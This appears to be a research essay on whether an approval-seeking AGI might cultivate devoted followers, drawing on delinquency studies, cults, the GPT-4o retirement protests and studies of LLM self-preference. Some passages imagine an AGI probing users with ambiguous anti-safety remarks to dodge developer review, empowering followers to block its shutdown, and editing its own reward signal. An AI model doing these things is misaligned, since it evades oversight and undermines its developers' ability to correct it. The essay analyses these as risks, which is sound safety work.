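*Self-esteem and delinquency revisited* followed the same sample for longer and found that self-esteem had little influence on later behaviour. But among boys who had started with low self-esteem, delinquency mostly raised it, as Kaplan predicted. A 1989 analysis that Tzeng and Yi cite also found this effect mainly in boys with extremely low self-esteem, though it used the same data. *Dynamics of Self-Esteem and Delinquency* (McCarthy and Hoge, 1984) surveyed other adolescents three times and found that delinquency slightly lowered self-esteem across ages, races and both sexes.

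Tzeng and Yi's study followed 1,532 young people in Taiwan from 2000 to 2006. When someone's self-esteem rose by one standard deviation, their delinquency fell by about a quarter. But those with the highest self-esteem tended to be more delinquent than this trend would predict, so feeling like a failure can't be the only reason people misbehave.

These studies give only weak support to the idea that delinquency repairs self-esteem, and that support comes mainly from boys who had very little self-esteem to begin with. This fits Cohen's theory, since popular and successful boys have no status problem to solve. But the studies test his theory only indirectly, because a boy can shoplift without friends to admire him, and can dislike himself even if his gang admires him.

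### When friends laugh at the right moment

Research on "deviancy training" looks more directly at approval. In deviancy training, friends encourage each other's bad behaviour, for instance by laughing when one of them talks about breaking rules. *When interventions harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) reports that deviancy training between adolescent friends predicted later increases in delinquency, drug use and violence. On its own, this could mean that boys who were already likely to do such things chose friends who laughed at talk of breaking rules.

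In one trial, researchers randomly assigned some high-risk teenagers to groups that taught self-control. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found that the groups led to more smoking and more teacher-reported delinquency over the next three years. According to *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention*, the same programme had improved the teenagers' relationships with their families. The harm seemed to come from the unstructured moments between activities, since deviancy training at those times, in which peers reward talk of rule-breaking, predicted which teenagers got worse. McCord suspected something similar in a much older programme, in which boys may have bragged to each other about their offences at summer camp.

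Dishion and his colleagues concluded that high-risk teenagers were more vulnerable to such groups than low-risk ones. But within the high-risk sample, Poulin and colleagues found the largest effects among teenagers who had not been very delinquent at the start, perhaps because they had the most to learn from the others.

The 1999 article started a long dispute about whether youth programmes should bring troubled teenagers together. The magazine Youth Today reported that people seemed to have stretched the theory further than the researchers intended. Two trials with bad results can't show that group programmes usually do harm, and the article claimed only that they sometimes do. The harm could also depend on how much unsupervised time a programme allows. But McCord (2003) argued in *Cures that harm* that many researchers never check whether a well-meant programme has made things worse, so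 harmful ones may be more common than the published studies suggest.

### Would an AGI look for its own gang?

Nobody has observed an approval-driven AGI doing any of this, so the case for it depends on an analogy with three premises. The AGI would have to face disapproval that it couldn't easily remove, find or start a group with a different standard, and give that group's approval enough weight to change what it wanted.

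The first premise is plausible for some kinds of disapproval. Even a very capable AGI couldn't please everyone. Any advice it gave about abortion would anger somebody, and some people would object to its existence. But it could usually win people over by doing better work, or deceive them, whereas Cohen's boys couldn't become star pupils by trying harder. Whether the remaining disapproval bothered the AGI the way school bothered Danny would depend on how much approval it was getting from everyone else.

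The second premise is the easiest to accept. Danny needed two friends with the same problem, and he risked ridicule each time he tested them. An AGI talking to millions of people could drop a slightly contemptuous remark about safety rules into a few thousand conversations and notice which users enjoyed it. Some of them would probably already admire what most people condemn. Developers who read the conversations might catch this, but they could easily overlook a remark ambiguous enough to take back.

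The third premise is the weakest. Gang members matter to each other partly because they meet every day and could physically hurt each other. An AGI might have nothing to gain or lose from its fans, and it might care about their devotion as little as Byrnes's son cared about the four-year-old who idolised him. The self-esteem studies also give reason to doubt that a deviant group's approval makes up for everyone else's disapproval, even in humans. But the premise could still be true. An AGI might admire people who share its interests, whatever else they believe. If its reward were a weighted sum of everyone's approval, a million fans with tiny weights could also outweigh fifty developers with large ones. Until somebody designs such a reward function, we can't say how likely that is.

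An AGI might drift toward such a group even if the first premise were false. The teenagers in the self-control groups didn't have to be failures for their friends' laughter to affect them. An AGI that everyone liked could change in a similar way if its most exciting users were happiest when it bent a rule.

If Sykes and Matza are right about how people come to break rules they believe in, developers might also get some warning before an AGI turned against their wishes. An AGI that still cared about their approval would need excuses before it could comfortably act against them. It might start calling its critics hypocrites, or insist that a rule it wanted to break protected nobody. Developers could look for a growing habit of making such excuses, although some of its critics might really be hypocrites, and some rules really do protect nobody.

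## Leaders and dependent followers in cults and high-control groups

In some groups, unlike Danny's gang, one leader's approval outweighs everybody else's, and the members depend on that leader for their friends, their beliefs and sometimes their meals. An approval-driven AGI might resemble a follower in such a group, won over by people who had learned how to please it. Or it might resemble the leader, surrounded by people who need it and never tell it it's wrong. The leader is probably the closer parallel for a machine that millions of people rely on.

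### What a high-control group does

A high-control group regulates its members' contacts, information and daily life so closely that they stand to lose a lot if they leave or dissent. The definition depends on practices rather than beliefs, so a political party can qualify and a small religion with odd doctrines may not. Most people would call these groups cults, but many scholars avoid the word because it condemns a group before anyone has examined it. They use "new religious movements" instead, though that term also covers many groups that let people come and go. Harvey (2025), in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, argues that abuse isn't unique to these movements, but that separation from society, a claim to be uniquely right and charismatic leadership can all make it worse.

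"Brainwashing" is even more disputed. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China, and in 1961 he described eight features of the settings where it took place. These included control over what people could hear, constant confession, and jargon that cut off argument. But many of Lifton's subjects had been prisoners, whereas people usually join cults voluntarily. Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, reports that nearly all scholars of new religions now reject brainwashing as an explanation. He says members don't lose their ability to think, and most groups influence them in much the same ways as armies and therapists do. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version, in which brainwashing makes it very hard for committed members to leave but plays no part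 in recruiting them.

### How a group's approval comes to matter most

Suppose Nina has just moved to a new city, and a friendly stranger invites her to dinner with his group. Everyone remembers her name and finds her fascinating. Critics of such groups call this "love bombing". At first the attention is only pleasant, because she hardly knows these people and their approval matters little to her.

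When a group starts meeting every evening, a member may stop seeing anyone else. In 1974, the sociologist Lewis Coser wrote about "greedy institutions", which demand undivided loyalty and usually get it without physically confining anyone. Some utopian communities forbade sex, and others forbade couples from being exclusive. Coser thought both rules served to keep couples from caring more about each other than about the community.

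The group also asks Nina to give up alcohol and wear an ugly brown coat. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in the 1990s why such pointless sacrifices can strengthen a church. Suppose, with invented numbers, that belonging is worth 10 to a devoted member and 3 to a half-hearted one who comes mainly for the food. If the embarrassment of wearing the coat takes away 5 for everybody, the half-hearted member leaves. The meetings improve once everyone there is keen, so belonging may now be worth 16 to the devoted member. Subtracting 5 for the embarrassment leaves her with 11, more than the original 10. Looking strange also puts off outsiders, so she spends more time with the group.

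By now Nina's friends in the group make up most of her approver set, and they can make their approval depend on loyalty without having to threaten her. When she asks why the leader needs a second house, everyone goes quiet, and nobody sits next to her at breakfast. After she apologises, they are warm to her again.

The sociologist Janja Lalich, who spent about ten years in a strict Marxist group in California, uses the term "bounded choice" to describe how members make choices when the group has shaped which options they can take seriously. Lalich also studied Heaven's Gate, whose 39 members killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board a spaceship. Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, quotes one member's farewell statement that once their leader had gone there would be "no reason to stay a moment longer". This made sense given what the member believed, and by then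 everyone whose opinion mattered to them believed the same.

### Most people say no

These methods fail with most people. The British sociologist Eileen Barker spent nearly seven years studying the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Of the more than 1,000 people who attended its London-area workshops in 1979, about 90% didn't join, and most of those who did left within two years. They were all interested enough to attend, so the church would have recruited a far smaller share of people picked at random.

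Dawson adds that converts are often young, educated and middle-class, and tend to have fewer ties to other people. He thinks this is because people with few ties have less to lose by doing something unconventional, not because groups prey on the lonely. Complete loners rarely join.

Barker's figures also show how a leader could end up among admirers without changing anyone's mind. If 1,000 people try a group and the 950 who dislike it leave, the other 50 will seem remarkably devoted. Similarly, if an AGI's critics stopped using it, average approval among its users would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

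### The flood that didn't come

One famous study seemed to show that followers become more devoted when their leader is proved wrong. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover, along with several paid observers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that committed members kept their faith when nothing happened. After Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had prevented the flood, members who had avoided publicity began to seek it. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people could ease by winning converts.

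Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's recently unsealed private papers. The researchers' notes describe Martin's followers working hard to convert visiting teenagers before the flood was due, so their later pursuit of publicity wasn't much of a change. The group broke up after the flood didn't come. Within months, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings that Martin's later followers compiled.

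The researchers had also interfered. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. A follower urged him to keep faith, and Riecken came back and announced that all his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began writing the message that explained away the prophecy's failure.

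Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the authors misled readers on purpose. The evidence about what happened before the predicted flood and about Riecken's meddling is strong, since much of it comes from the researchers themselves. The evidence that members lost faith is mixed. Kelly accepts that members went on believing for a few days, and he found no record that Martin's two most important followers ever formally recanted. They and Martin kept believing in messages from aliens, but Kelly doesn't count this as persistence because it wasn't belief in this particular prophecy.

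Dawson and another scholar of religion, J. Gordon Melton, had concluded from reviews of many groups that religions often survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to study, and that some of the groups in those reviews had in fact collapsed. How often followers stay is therefore unsettled, but Martin's group is no longer good evidence that a failed prophecy makes them more devoted. The notes still give a rare close view of a leader. Although several believers were in the house with her that night, she was in despair until the one she admired most came back.

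### Why Jim Jones kept testing his followers

Jim Jones founded a church called Peoples Temple in Indianapolis and won followers partly by giving them free food and helping them find jobs. After the group moved to California, members had to hand over most of their money. *Dilemmas of Charismatic Leadership* (Johnson, 1979) describes how Jones broke up members' families and staged fake healings, passing off rotting chicken livers as tumours. By the mid-1970s he could fill buses with supporters for a political rally, and he knew the mayor of San Francisco.

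Johnson suggests that this success made Jones less secure, because he couldn't keep a close bond with every member of a large organisation and the politicians he met were far more powerful than he was. In the late 1970s he and many of his followers moved to the jungle of Guyana, where they built a settlement called Jonestown. He had no rivals there, and his followers had almost nobody else to turn to.

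Jones had his followers' devotion but kept testing it. Earlier, in San Francisco, he had given his inner circle wine and then told them, falsely, that it was poison. At Jonestown, according to survivors quoted in Time's *Cult of Death*, loudspeakers woke everyone for "white nights", when they lined up for a drink they believed would kill them. Jones then told them it was harmless and that they had passed a loyalty test. Roller (1978), a resident, describes one of these nights in her journal, *Edith Roller*. She proposed sending the young people to fight for a revolution in Africa instead of letting them die. Jones announced that they had no alternative and that the poison would take about 45 minutes.

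Johnson's explanation is that people can go through a ritual without meaning it. A leader who wants proof of sincerity therefore needs a test so overwhelming that hardly anyone could fake it. But each test makes the next one less convincing, because someone who has drunk fake poison once may guess that the second cup is fake too.

*Freedom and Loyalty* reports that, from as early as 1973, Jones's threats of group suicide generally followed defections. Two women in responsible positions left in the months before November 1978. Then Congressman Leo Ryan visited, and some residents wanted to go home with him. Gunmen killed Ryan and four others, and more than 900 people died at Jonestown, about a third of them children. CDAMM's *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ* calls the Jonestown deaths mass murder and suicide. Armed guards stood by while people drank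 poison. Johnson takes the guards as a sign that Jones still didn't trust his followers to obey.

Dawson thinks leaders like Jones are insecure because their authority is charismatic. Unlike a judge, whose authority comes from her office, a charismatic leader has authority only while followers see something extraordinary in him, so he has to keep up his image and produce new successes. He also has to stop followers from identifying with him too completely and turn a personal following into a working organisation. Dawson argues that in the groups that became violent, leaders handled these problems badly and passed on their growing desperation to everyone else.

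Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, had several thousand adoring followers, some of whom paid a million yen to drink a vial of his blood, but he evidently still cared what everyone else thought. In 1990 he stood for parliament, predicted that he would come first, and received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes in his district. Walliss recounts that Asahara took this as a scornful rejection, announced that Aum would now save only its own members, and secretly began to develop chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 Aum released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

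Neither man seems to have been satisfied by devoted followers, but there are other ways to read their behaviour. Jones may have staged the white nights to find out who might betray him, or because he enjoyed power, and he was taking a lot of drugs. Johnson admits that nobody can know whether his theory describes Jones's actual motives. We also hear about these leaders because their groups ended in disaster. Walliss and Dawson both stress that most charismatic leaders never turn violent, and leaders who are content with a small following rarely make the news.

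An AGI might have less reason than Jones to test its followers' loyalty. If it could read their private messages, it would know who was wavering without a poison test. But defections might worry it more than they worried Jones if it depended on its followers to stop its developers from switching it off.

### What a dependent follower's praise is worth

The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave a reason why followers like these might never satisfy a leader. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he imagines two people who each want the other to recognise them as free and independent. They fight, and the one who is more afraid of dying gives in and becomes the other's servant. The servant now recognises the winner, but the winner doesn't regard the servant as free or independent, so this recognition can't give him what he fought for. People still argue about how to read the passage, but the basic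 point is easy to see in a king who wants to be thought witty and hears laughter only from courtiers who depend on him.

Hegel's argument is about the weights in the approval formula. It works if weight depends on something like admiration, as Byrnes used to think. If weight depends on stakes instead, a leader could despise his followers and still crave their approval, because he would not be a leader without them. Jones's reaction to a few defectors fits the stakes version quite well.

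The other argument is about information. Suppose a preacher's sermons are good half the time, and he wants to know about today's. How much he learns from praise depends on how often the listener would have praised a bad sermon:

| Listener | Praises a good sermon | Praises a bad sermon | Chance the sermon was good, given praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest critic | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Polite friend | 90% | 60% | 60% |
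| Follower who dares not disagree | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The follower's praise leaves the preacher where he started, and so would the same praise from a thousand followers like that one.

The economist Timur Kuran has written about people who hide what they want because they fear the consequences of saying it. He used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. A leader can also get empty praise without frightening anybody. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast considers a manager who checks her workers' reports against her own impression because she has nothing better to check them against. A worker who wants a good assessment will try to guess her opinion and slant his report toward it, even if she sincerely wants the truth.

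Other followers sincerely adore the preacher. He can learn from their praise that they are pleased, but he can't learn anything about the sermon from it if they would have loved any sermon.

Both arguments show that dependent approval has little value, but it can still be rewarding. In a 2010 study, the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found that flattery from a shop improved people's gut feelings about it even when they knew the shop only wanted their money. A reward signal may likewise register approval regardless of its value. For example, Hegel's and Prendergast's arguments would not affect a reward function that simply counted signs of pleasure in human faces.

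A reward closer to Byrnes's proposal might do somewhat better, because it depends on what the agent believes other people feel. If the agent knew a follower was faking approval out of fear, it would estimate that follower's actual approval as low. But it would still be rewarded for sincere adoration from people who knew little about its work. The agent would need a separate reason to discount that adoration, such as wanting to know whether it was right.

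### People devoted to a chatbot

Some people are already very attached to particular AI systems. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend or a partner, and others missed the way it wrote. Users campaigned online under the slogan "keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, people protested again. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this could be hundreds of thousands of people.

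This doesn't show that GPT-4o wanted or sought followers. A more ordinary explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Such training can make a model more agreeable without making it care who agrees with it.

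The protesters weren't in a high-control group either. Nobody cut them off from their families, and they could close the app whenever they liked. They were still loyal, and their complaints helped keep the model available for another six months. An approval-driven AGI in GPT-4o's place would have had two groups to care about, the developers who wanted to replace it and the users who begged them not to.

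## Whether a circle of admirers would satisfy an approval-driven agent

In April 2025, a reader commenting on Byrnes's essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* asked why, if approval is so rewarding, so few people form small groups and spend all day admiring each other. The reader was almost certainly Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory and AI, since he refers to Dai's essay *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* as his own work.

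Dai and Byrnes had been discussing reward hacking, or getting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Dai brought up a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death instead of giving away a secret. If people simply chased reward, the man would talk to stop the pain, so Dai suspected that evolution had given the brain complicated protections against such shortcuts. Byrnes thought the explanation was simpler. In his view, the reward function includes both pain and approval, and the man keeps quiet if the thought of being admired outweighs the pain.

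A drive strong enough to make someone die under torture ought to be strong enough to keep him at home with a few flatterers. Byrnes said he couldn't be sure why it doesn't, because he doesn't yet understand everything about human social instincts. He suggested that people do form such groups and value them, that they take guaranteed admirers for granted, and that two people who want different things can't both give way to each other. These points are about humans, and an AGI might differ in ways that matter for each of them.

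### Friends who admire each other

Best friends often consider each other brilliant, so to some extent people already do what Dai described. This rarely takes over anyone's life, probably because approval is only one of dozens of things humans find rewarding. Friends who adore each other still get hungry and tired, and they may have children to look after.

An AGI might have much less reason than a person to leave a circle of admirers. It wouldn't need to eat or sleep, and if its programmers gave it a strong drive for approval and only a few weak drives besides, it could stay indefinitely. They could instead give it another strong drive, such as a hatred of being confused. It would then have a reason to leave, because praise wouldn't explain what confused it.

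Friends also tell each other when a business idea is stupid, so people's happiness with their friends doesn't show that they would be happy with a group that only praised them.

### Taking admirers for granted

Byrnes's second suggestion follows from his view that someone's approval matters more to you when the stakes feel higher. Suppose Zoe admires you so much that she will think you're great and help you whatever you do. Talking to her then becomes less exciting, her compliments stop meaning much, and you look for somebody harder to impress. Byrnes allows for exceptions where something else keeps talking to her exciting, such as when you are madly in love with her or she is president of the United States.

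If an AGI worked like this, it would get bored of flatterers even without a rule against them. The evidence is thin, though, because Byrnes relies mostly on everyday experience and neither he nor Dai cites an experiment. Cult leaders who kept demanding more from devoted followers fit the idea, but they may have had other motives.

It also isn't clear whether praise loses its force because it is guaranteed or just because it is familiar. Researchers could test this by having the same person praise a participant over several weeks and measuring the participant's pupils, which widen within about a second of a burst of arousal. Some participants would hear praise for everything they did. Others would hear it just as often, but from someone they knew praised only good work. If guaranteed praise is the problem, the first group should lose interest faster. If both groups lost interest at the same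 rate, even a demanding teacher's praise would wear out, and an AGI that got tired of its flatterers might also get tired of its critics.

### Trains and dinosaurs

The remaining suggestion comes from *Social status part 1/2*, in which Byrnes describes everyday life as full of small negotiations. For example, two friends want to eat at different restaurants, or each would rather talk than listen. Someone who always gives way ends up with food she likes less and conversations that interest her less. Because she is worse off, her giving way is convincing evidence that she admires or fears the other person. Two people with different wishes can't both give way at once, so they can't both receive this evidence at the same time.

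Dai asked why people don't come to want the same things. Trains and dinosaurs are of no practical use to most of the people who love them, so everybody could pick the same one and get along.

Byrnes replied with a story about two eight-year-olds. Joey read a book about trains last night, and Billy read one about dinosaurs. At break time each is desperate to tell the other what he learned, because seeing the other boy's face light up is rewarding. So Joey keeps changing the subject to trains, and Billy keeps changing it to dinosaurs. It wouldn't help if they had both read the same book about bulldozers, because each would already know everything the other had to say, and neither could impress the other.

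The boys could take turns, with ten minutes of trains followed by ten minutes of dinosaurs, so that each has an audience. The conflict makes it hard for two people to be admired at the same moment, but they can still admire each other over an afternoon.

An AGI could discuss trains with Joey and dinosaurs with Billy in separate conversations at the same time, and it might not mind which subject it talked about. It would also know more about both subjects than either of them, so it would never run out of ways to impress them.

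Byrnes's argument is about mutual admiration among equals, but an AGI could be surrounded by people who admired it and got little admiration back. If their wishes conflicted with the AGI's, they might give way, as a guru's followers do. The argument is stronger against a circle of the AGI's identical copies because, although they might agree about everything, they would all have the same knowledge.

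The story also suggests that such an AGI might prefer people who know little. A child is easier to impress with facts about trains than a railway engineer, who has already heard most of them. If the AGI is rewarded for impressing people, it has a reason to spend its time with the child unless the engineer's approval carries more weight.

Some leaders may keep submissive followers for a different reason. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a separate drive to feel feared, which makes other people's submission rewarding. A leader with this drive could enjoy frightened followers even after their praise stopped mattering to him. Programmers could leave this drive out of an AGI.

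### Replacing admirers who have become dull

This example, with invented numbers, shows how an AGI could get around the problem of taking admirers for granted. Suppose it can spend each conversation with either a critic or a follower. The critic is usually only mildly pleased (0.3), but the stakes with her stay at 1.0, so each conversation brings a reward of 0.30. The follower is always delighted (1.0), but the stakes with him start at 0.5 and halve every ten meetings.

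| Meeting with the same follower | Reward from the follower | Reward from the critic |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fourth repeat | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Seventh repeat | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Eighth repeat | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Twentieth repeat | 0.13 | 0.30 |

If only one follower is available, the AGI would do better with the critic from the eighth repeat meeting onward. But if it replaces each follower after five meetings, its average reward is about 0.44, and the critic never becomes the better choice.

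This works only if new followers are easy to find. The first eight conversations with a follower bring about 0.78 more in total than eight conversations with the critic. If the effort of finding each new follower reduced that total by more than 0.78, the AGI would do better to stay with the critic. Humans have a harder time replacing their flatterers. A guru in a village with 40 willing admirers would run out of new ones after 320 conversations, and would then prefer the critic. An AGI with ten million admirers could have 80 million conversations before running out, and by then more people might have signed up.

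An AGI's tendency to lose interest in its admirers therefore gives some protection if new admirers are hard to get, but very little otherwise. It might even make the AGI want more admirers, since each one would satisfy it only briefly.

The calculation assumes that every new follower feels new to the AGI, which may be wrong. In Byrnes's theory, the brain learns to predict how encounters will go and applies what it learns to similar people. After a thousand users who loved everything it did, an AGI might expect the same from the next one and be bored from the start. If the stakes with each new follower began 10% lower than with the one before, the fifth follower would already bring less reward on average than the critic. An AGI could slow this decline by choosing followers who were as different from each other as possible.

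The calculation also assumes that the AGI considers only one approver at a time. If its reward adds up everybody's approval at once, followers it finds dull still count. After a hundred repeat meetings, a follower adds only about 0.0005 to the reward, but a million such followers add almost 500, compared with 15 from fifty critics.

### Keeping the stakes high

The AGI could also keep its old followers and make their approval exciting again by giving them power, as Byrnes's exceptions suggest. If an admirer's praise stays exciting when she is president, an AGI could help its most devoted follower become president. Or it could let its followers control something it needs, such as part of its electricity supply. A follower with stakes of 1.0 who always approved would bring 1.0 per conversation, more than three times as much as the critic. This would be bad for everyone else, because the AGI's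 boredom with flattery would lead it to give its flatterers power.

Another way is to make their approval less certain. Jim Jones's loyalty tests may have worked like this, since he couldn't be sure that everyone would pass. But really uncertain approval is sometimes withheld. An AGI that let its followers judge it honestly would raise the stakes, but those followers would be a bit more like critics.

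An AGI that could edit its own code might strengthen the signal that marks an encounter as important. If it worked like a human, it would have to be careful not to strengthen the signal too much. Byrnes thinks very strong arousal can feel bad in itself, because in a high-stakes situation the brain assumes things are going badly unless it has good evidence that they are going well. For example, someone about to sing at a friend's wedding may feel sick even though every guest is on her side. But a devoted follower's delight is fairly good evidence that things are going well, so this problem might not limit the AGI much.

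### Whether the AGI would want this

An AGI might not set out to build a circle of admirers, even if one would bring it more reward, because the agents Byrnes has in mind needn't want reward itself. He imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever a big red button is pressed. It will probably want the button pressed, and may try to seize control of it. But it may not want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind the button, even if it knows exactly how they work, because that would destroy the thing it cares about and brainwash it into caring about something else. Similarly, people can fully understand how cocaine works and still decide not to try it.

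An AGI that had come to want its developers' respect would judge a plan to replace them with flatterers by what it wanted at the time, and might find the plan repulsive. Humans often react this way to empty praise. Byrnes discusses a mathematician who could secretly learn the solution to a famous problem and take all the credit. He thinks some people would accept, but many wouldn't find it appealing to be admired under false pretences.

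This protects an agent that sees the change coming. But Byrnes also says that trying an addictive drug changes what people want, so they will want it again. An AGI might get its first taste of devoted admirers by accident. If it helped a thousand people with their tax returns, and thirty of them told it that it was the most brilliant being they had ever met, it might look forward slightly more to hearing from those thirty again, without ever having had a plan that it could find repulsive.

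Another commenter worried that getting an agent to care about the right thing is very delicate, because one that was too stupid would be happy watching videos of the button and one that was too clever would go for the wires. Byrnes replied that an agent that kept learning would soon notice that the videos brought no reward and stop watching them. Continued learning wouldn't help with sincere admirers, because their approval does bring reward, so the agent would learn to go back for more. Byrnes seems to think humans are vulnerable too, since he has mentioned the possibility that people will all become addicted to sycophantic digital friends.

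Dai finds it plausible that humans would deliberately choose something similar if they thought about it for long enough, such as direct stimulation of the brain's reward system or a virtual reality with artificial friends. He doesn't want this yet because people may still discover good arguments against it, and because by waiting they could have more of it, of better quality, later. He expects that neither reason will last forever. If he is right, an AGI with human-like drives might think carefully about its life and choose a circle of admirers without making a mistake by its own standards.

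That would be a problem for an idea Byrnes had raised earlier in the exchange. He suggested that if nobody can predict what an AGI will end up wanting, people could give it social and moral drives they were happy with and then accept the outcome, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. Dai objected that later generations have so far been able to repair earlier ones' mistakes, whereas an AGI's mistakes might be permanent. Byrnes agreed that relying on a single powerful AGI would be bad, but doubted it was avoidable and said he was looking for the least bad option.

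### Whether designers should want praise to fade

Nobody knows whether an AGI would get bored of its admirers. It might have little at stake with anyone, so its designers would have to decide what makes an encounter matter to it. If they gave each person a fixed weight, the follower in the illustration would bring 0.50 every time, and even a single flatterer would be worth more to the AGI than the critic.

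Making praise fade causes a different problem. Suppose Ruth, a developer, generally approves of the AGI's work (0.6) because the work is good. The stakes with her start at 1.0 but halve every ten meetings as the AGI comes to count on her approval. From the eleventh repeat meeting, she matters less to the AGI than the critic does. By then, a new flatterer matters more to it than either of them.

Ruth isn't a flatterer, and she would be appalled if the AGI lied to her. But if it never lies to her, it never sees her appalled, and from its experience alone her approval looks as guaranteed as a follower's. Her approval would therefore mean less to it the better it behaved. The AGI might avoid this by imagining how she would react to a lie, since in Byrnes's theory imagined disapproval can also hurt. No one knows whether that would be enough to keep her approval important to it.

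People who give approval inconsistently would have an advantage with an AGI that lost interest in reliable approval. It could become attached to a user who praised it unpredictably to control it, and neglect the developers who had always treated it fairly.

Designers might do better to give less weight to approval that someone would have given whatever the AGI did, rather than to approval that is merely repeated. Ruth's approval would then still count for a lot, while a flatterer's would count for less even at the first meeting. But the AGI would have to judge correctly how each person would have reacted to bad work, and it would have a reason to think well of people who praised it. The rule also wouldn't exclude users with strict standards who sincerely admired the AGI for doing something terrible.

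## Approval from other AI systems and from the agent's own copies

An AGI that lost interest in human approval, or ran out of people to give it, could seek approval from machines. If fifty developers each reacted to its work ten times a day, they would produce 500 reactions. Ten thousand copies of the AGI, each reacting once a minute around the clock, would produce 14.4 million a day. The copies would also tend to approve, because they would share the standards that led the AGI to do the work the way it did.

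Approval from copies would be rewarding only if the copies got through the gate and carried some weight. If the gate worked like the human one, which relies on faces and voices, a copy that communicated in text might not pass, though one with a friendly voice might. Programmers could also write a rule that excluded machines. A copy that did pass might still not interest the AGI until the two had done different work, because before then it would have nothing new to tell the AGI. If one spent a week on protein folding and the other on Brazilian tax law, each would have plenty to tell the other. Copies that compete for the same computers might also have more at stake with each other than with most people.

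Researchers can test how favourably today's language models judge their own work and each other's, and what happens when developers train models on such judgments, but they can't run these tests on an approval-driven AGI. None of today's models is known to have a drive for approval, so "prefers" here means only that a model chooses something more often or gives it a higher score.

### Do AI judges favour their own work?

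Developers often have a language model grade other models' answers because paying people to do it is slow and expensive. Sometimes the grader also wrote one of the answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this case with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model summarised news articles, then compared its own summaries with those by a person or another model, without being told who had written which. The models tended to favour their own.

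GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time when asked. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the models that got better at this also preferred their own summaries more strongly. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary with their own name on it even when the researchers had swapped the names.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with separate judgments of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when capable models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more biased toward its own answer than a weaker model was when it was wrong.

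A model may favour its own wrong answer because it is confused about the question, not because the answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favoured their own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Usually they didn't, or not by much. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this check. On one multiple-choice test, a small Llama model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers almost the same. A large Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 62%, 19 points more than it gave others', but that result comes from only 50 questions.

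Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200 written by people, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored the selections out of seven without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

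However, all ten models scored a selection higher when the label called it "your own selection" than when the label said it came from another language model, whether or not the label was true. The difference was about 0.4 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, found that models clearly preferred their own answers even without labels. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked about real clinical decisions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol and about a third of a place for the smallest Qwen model. Showing the models which model wrote each answer made the gap slightly smaller, which doesn't fit well with the effect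 of labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

Differences in quality can't explain this result, because every judge ranked the same answers. But Sol may have its own standard for a good answer. If it judges that doctors want a short answer with the dose first, it will write answers like that and rank them highly whoever wrote them. The study doesn't show whether Sol or the other models judged better, because doctors hadn't finished checking the answers.

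Whether Sol is biased or right matters a lot to someone choosing a medical chatbot. An approval-driven AGI would gain from its copies' approval in either case, as long as they approved of its work more than other judges did. The copies wouldn't have to recognise its work or feel loyal to the AGI. The AGI would gain less from copying itself if the copies liked its work only because the work was good, since competent people would like it too.

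### A shared taste for AI writing

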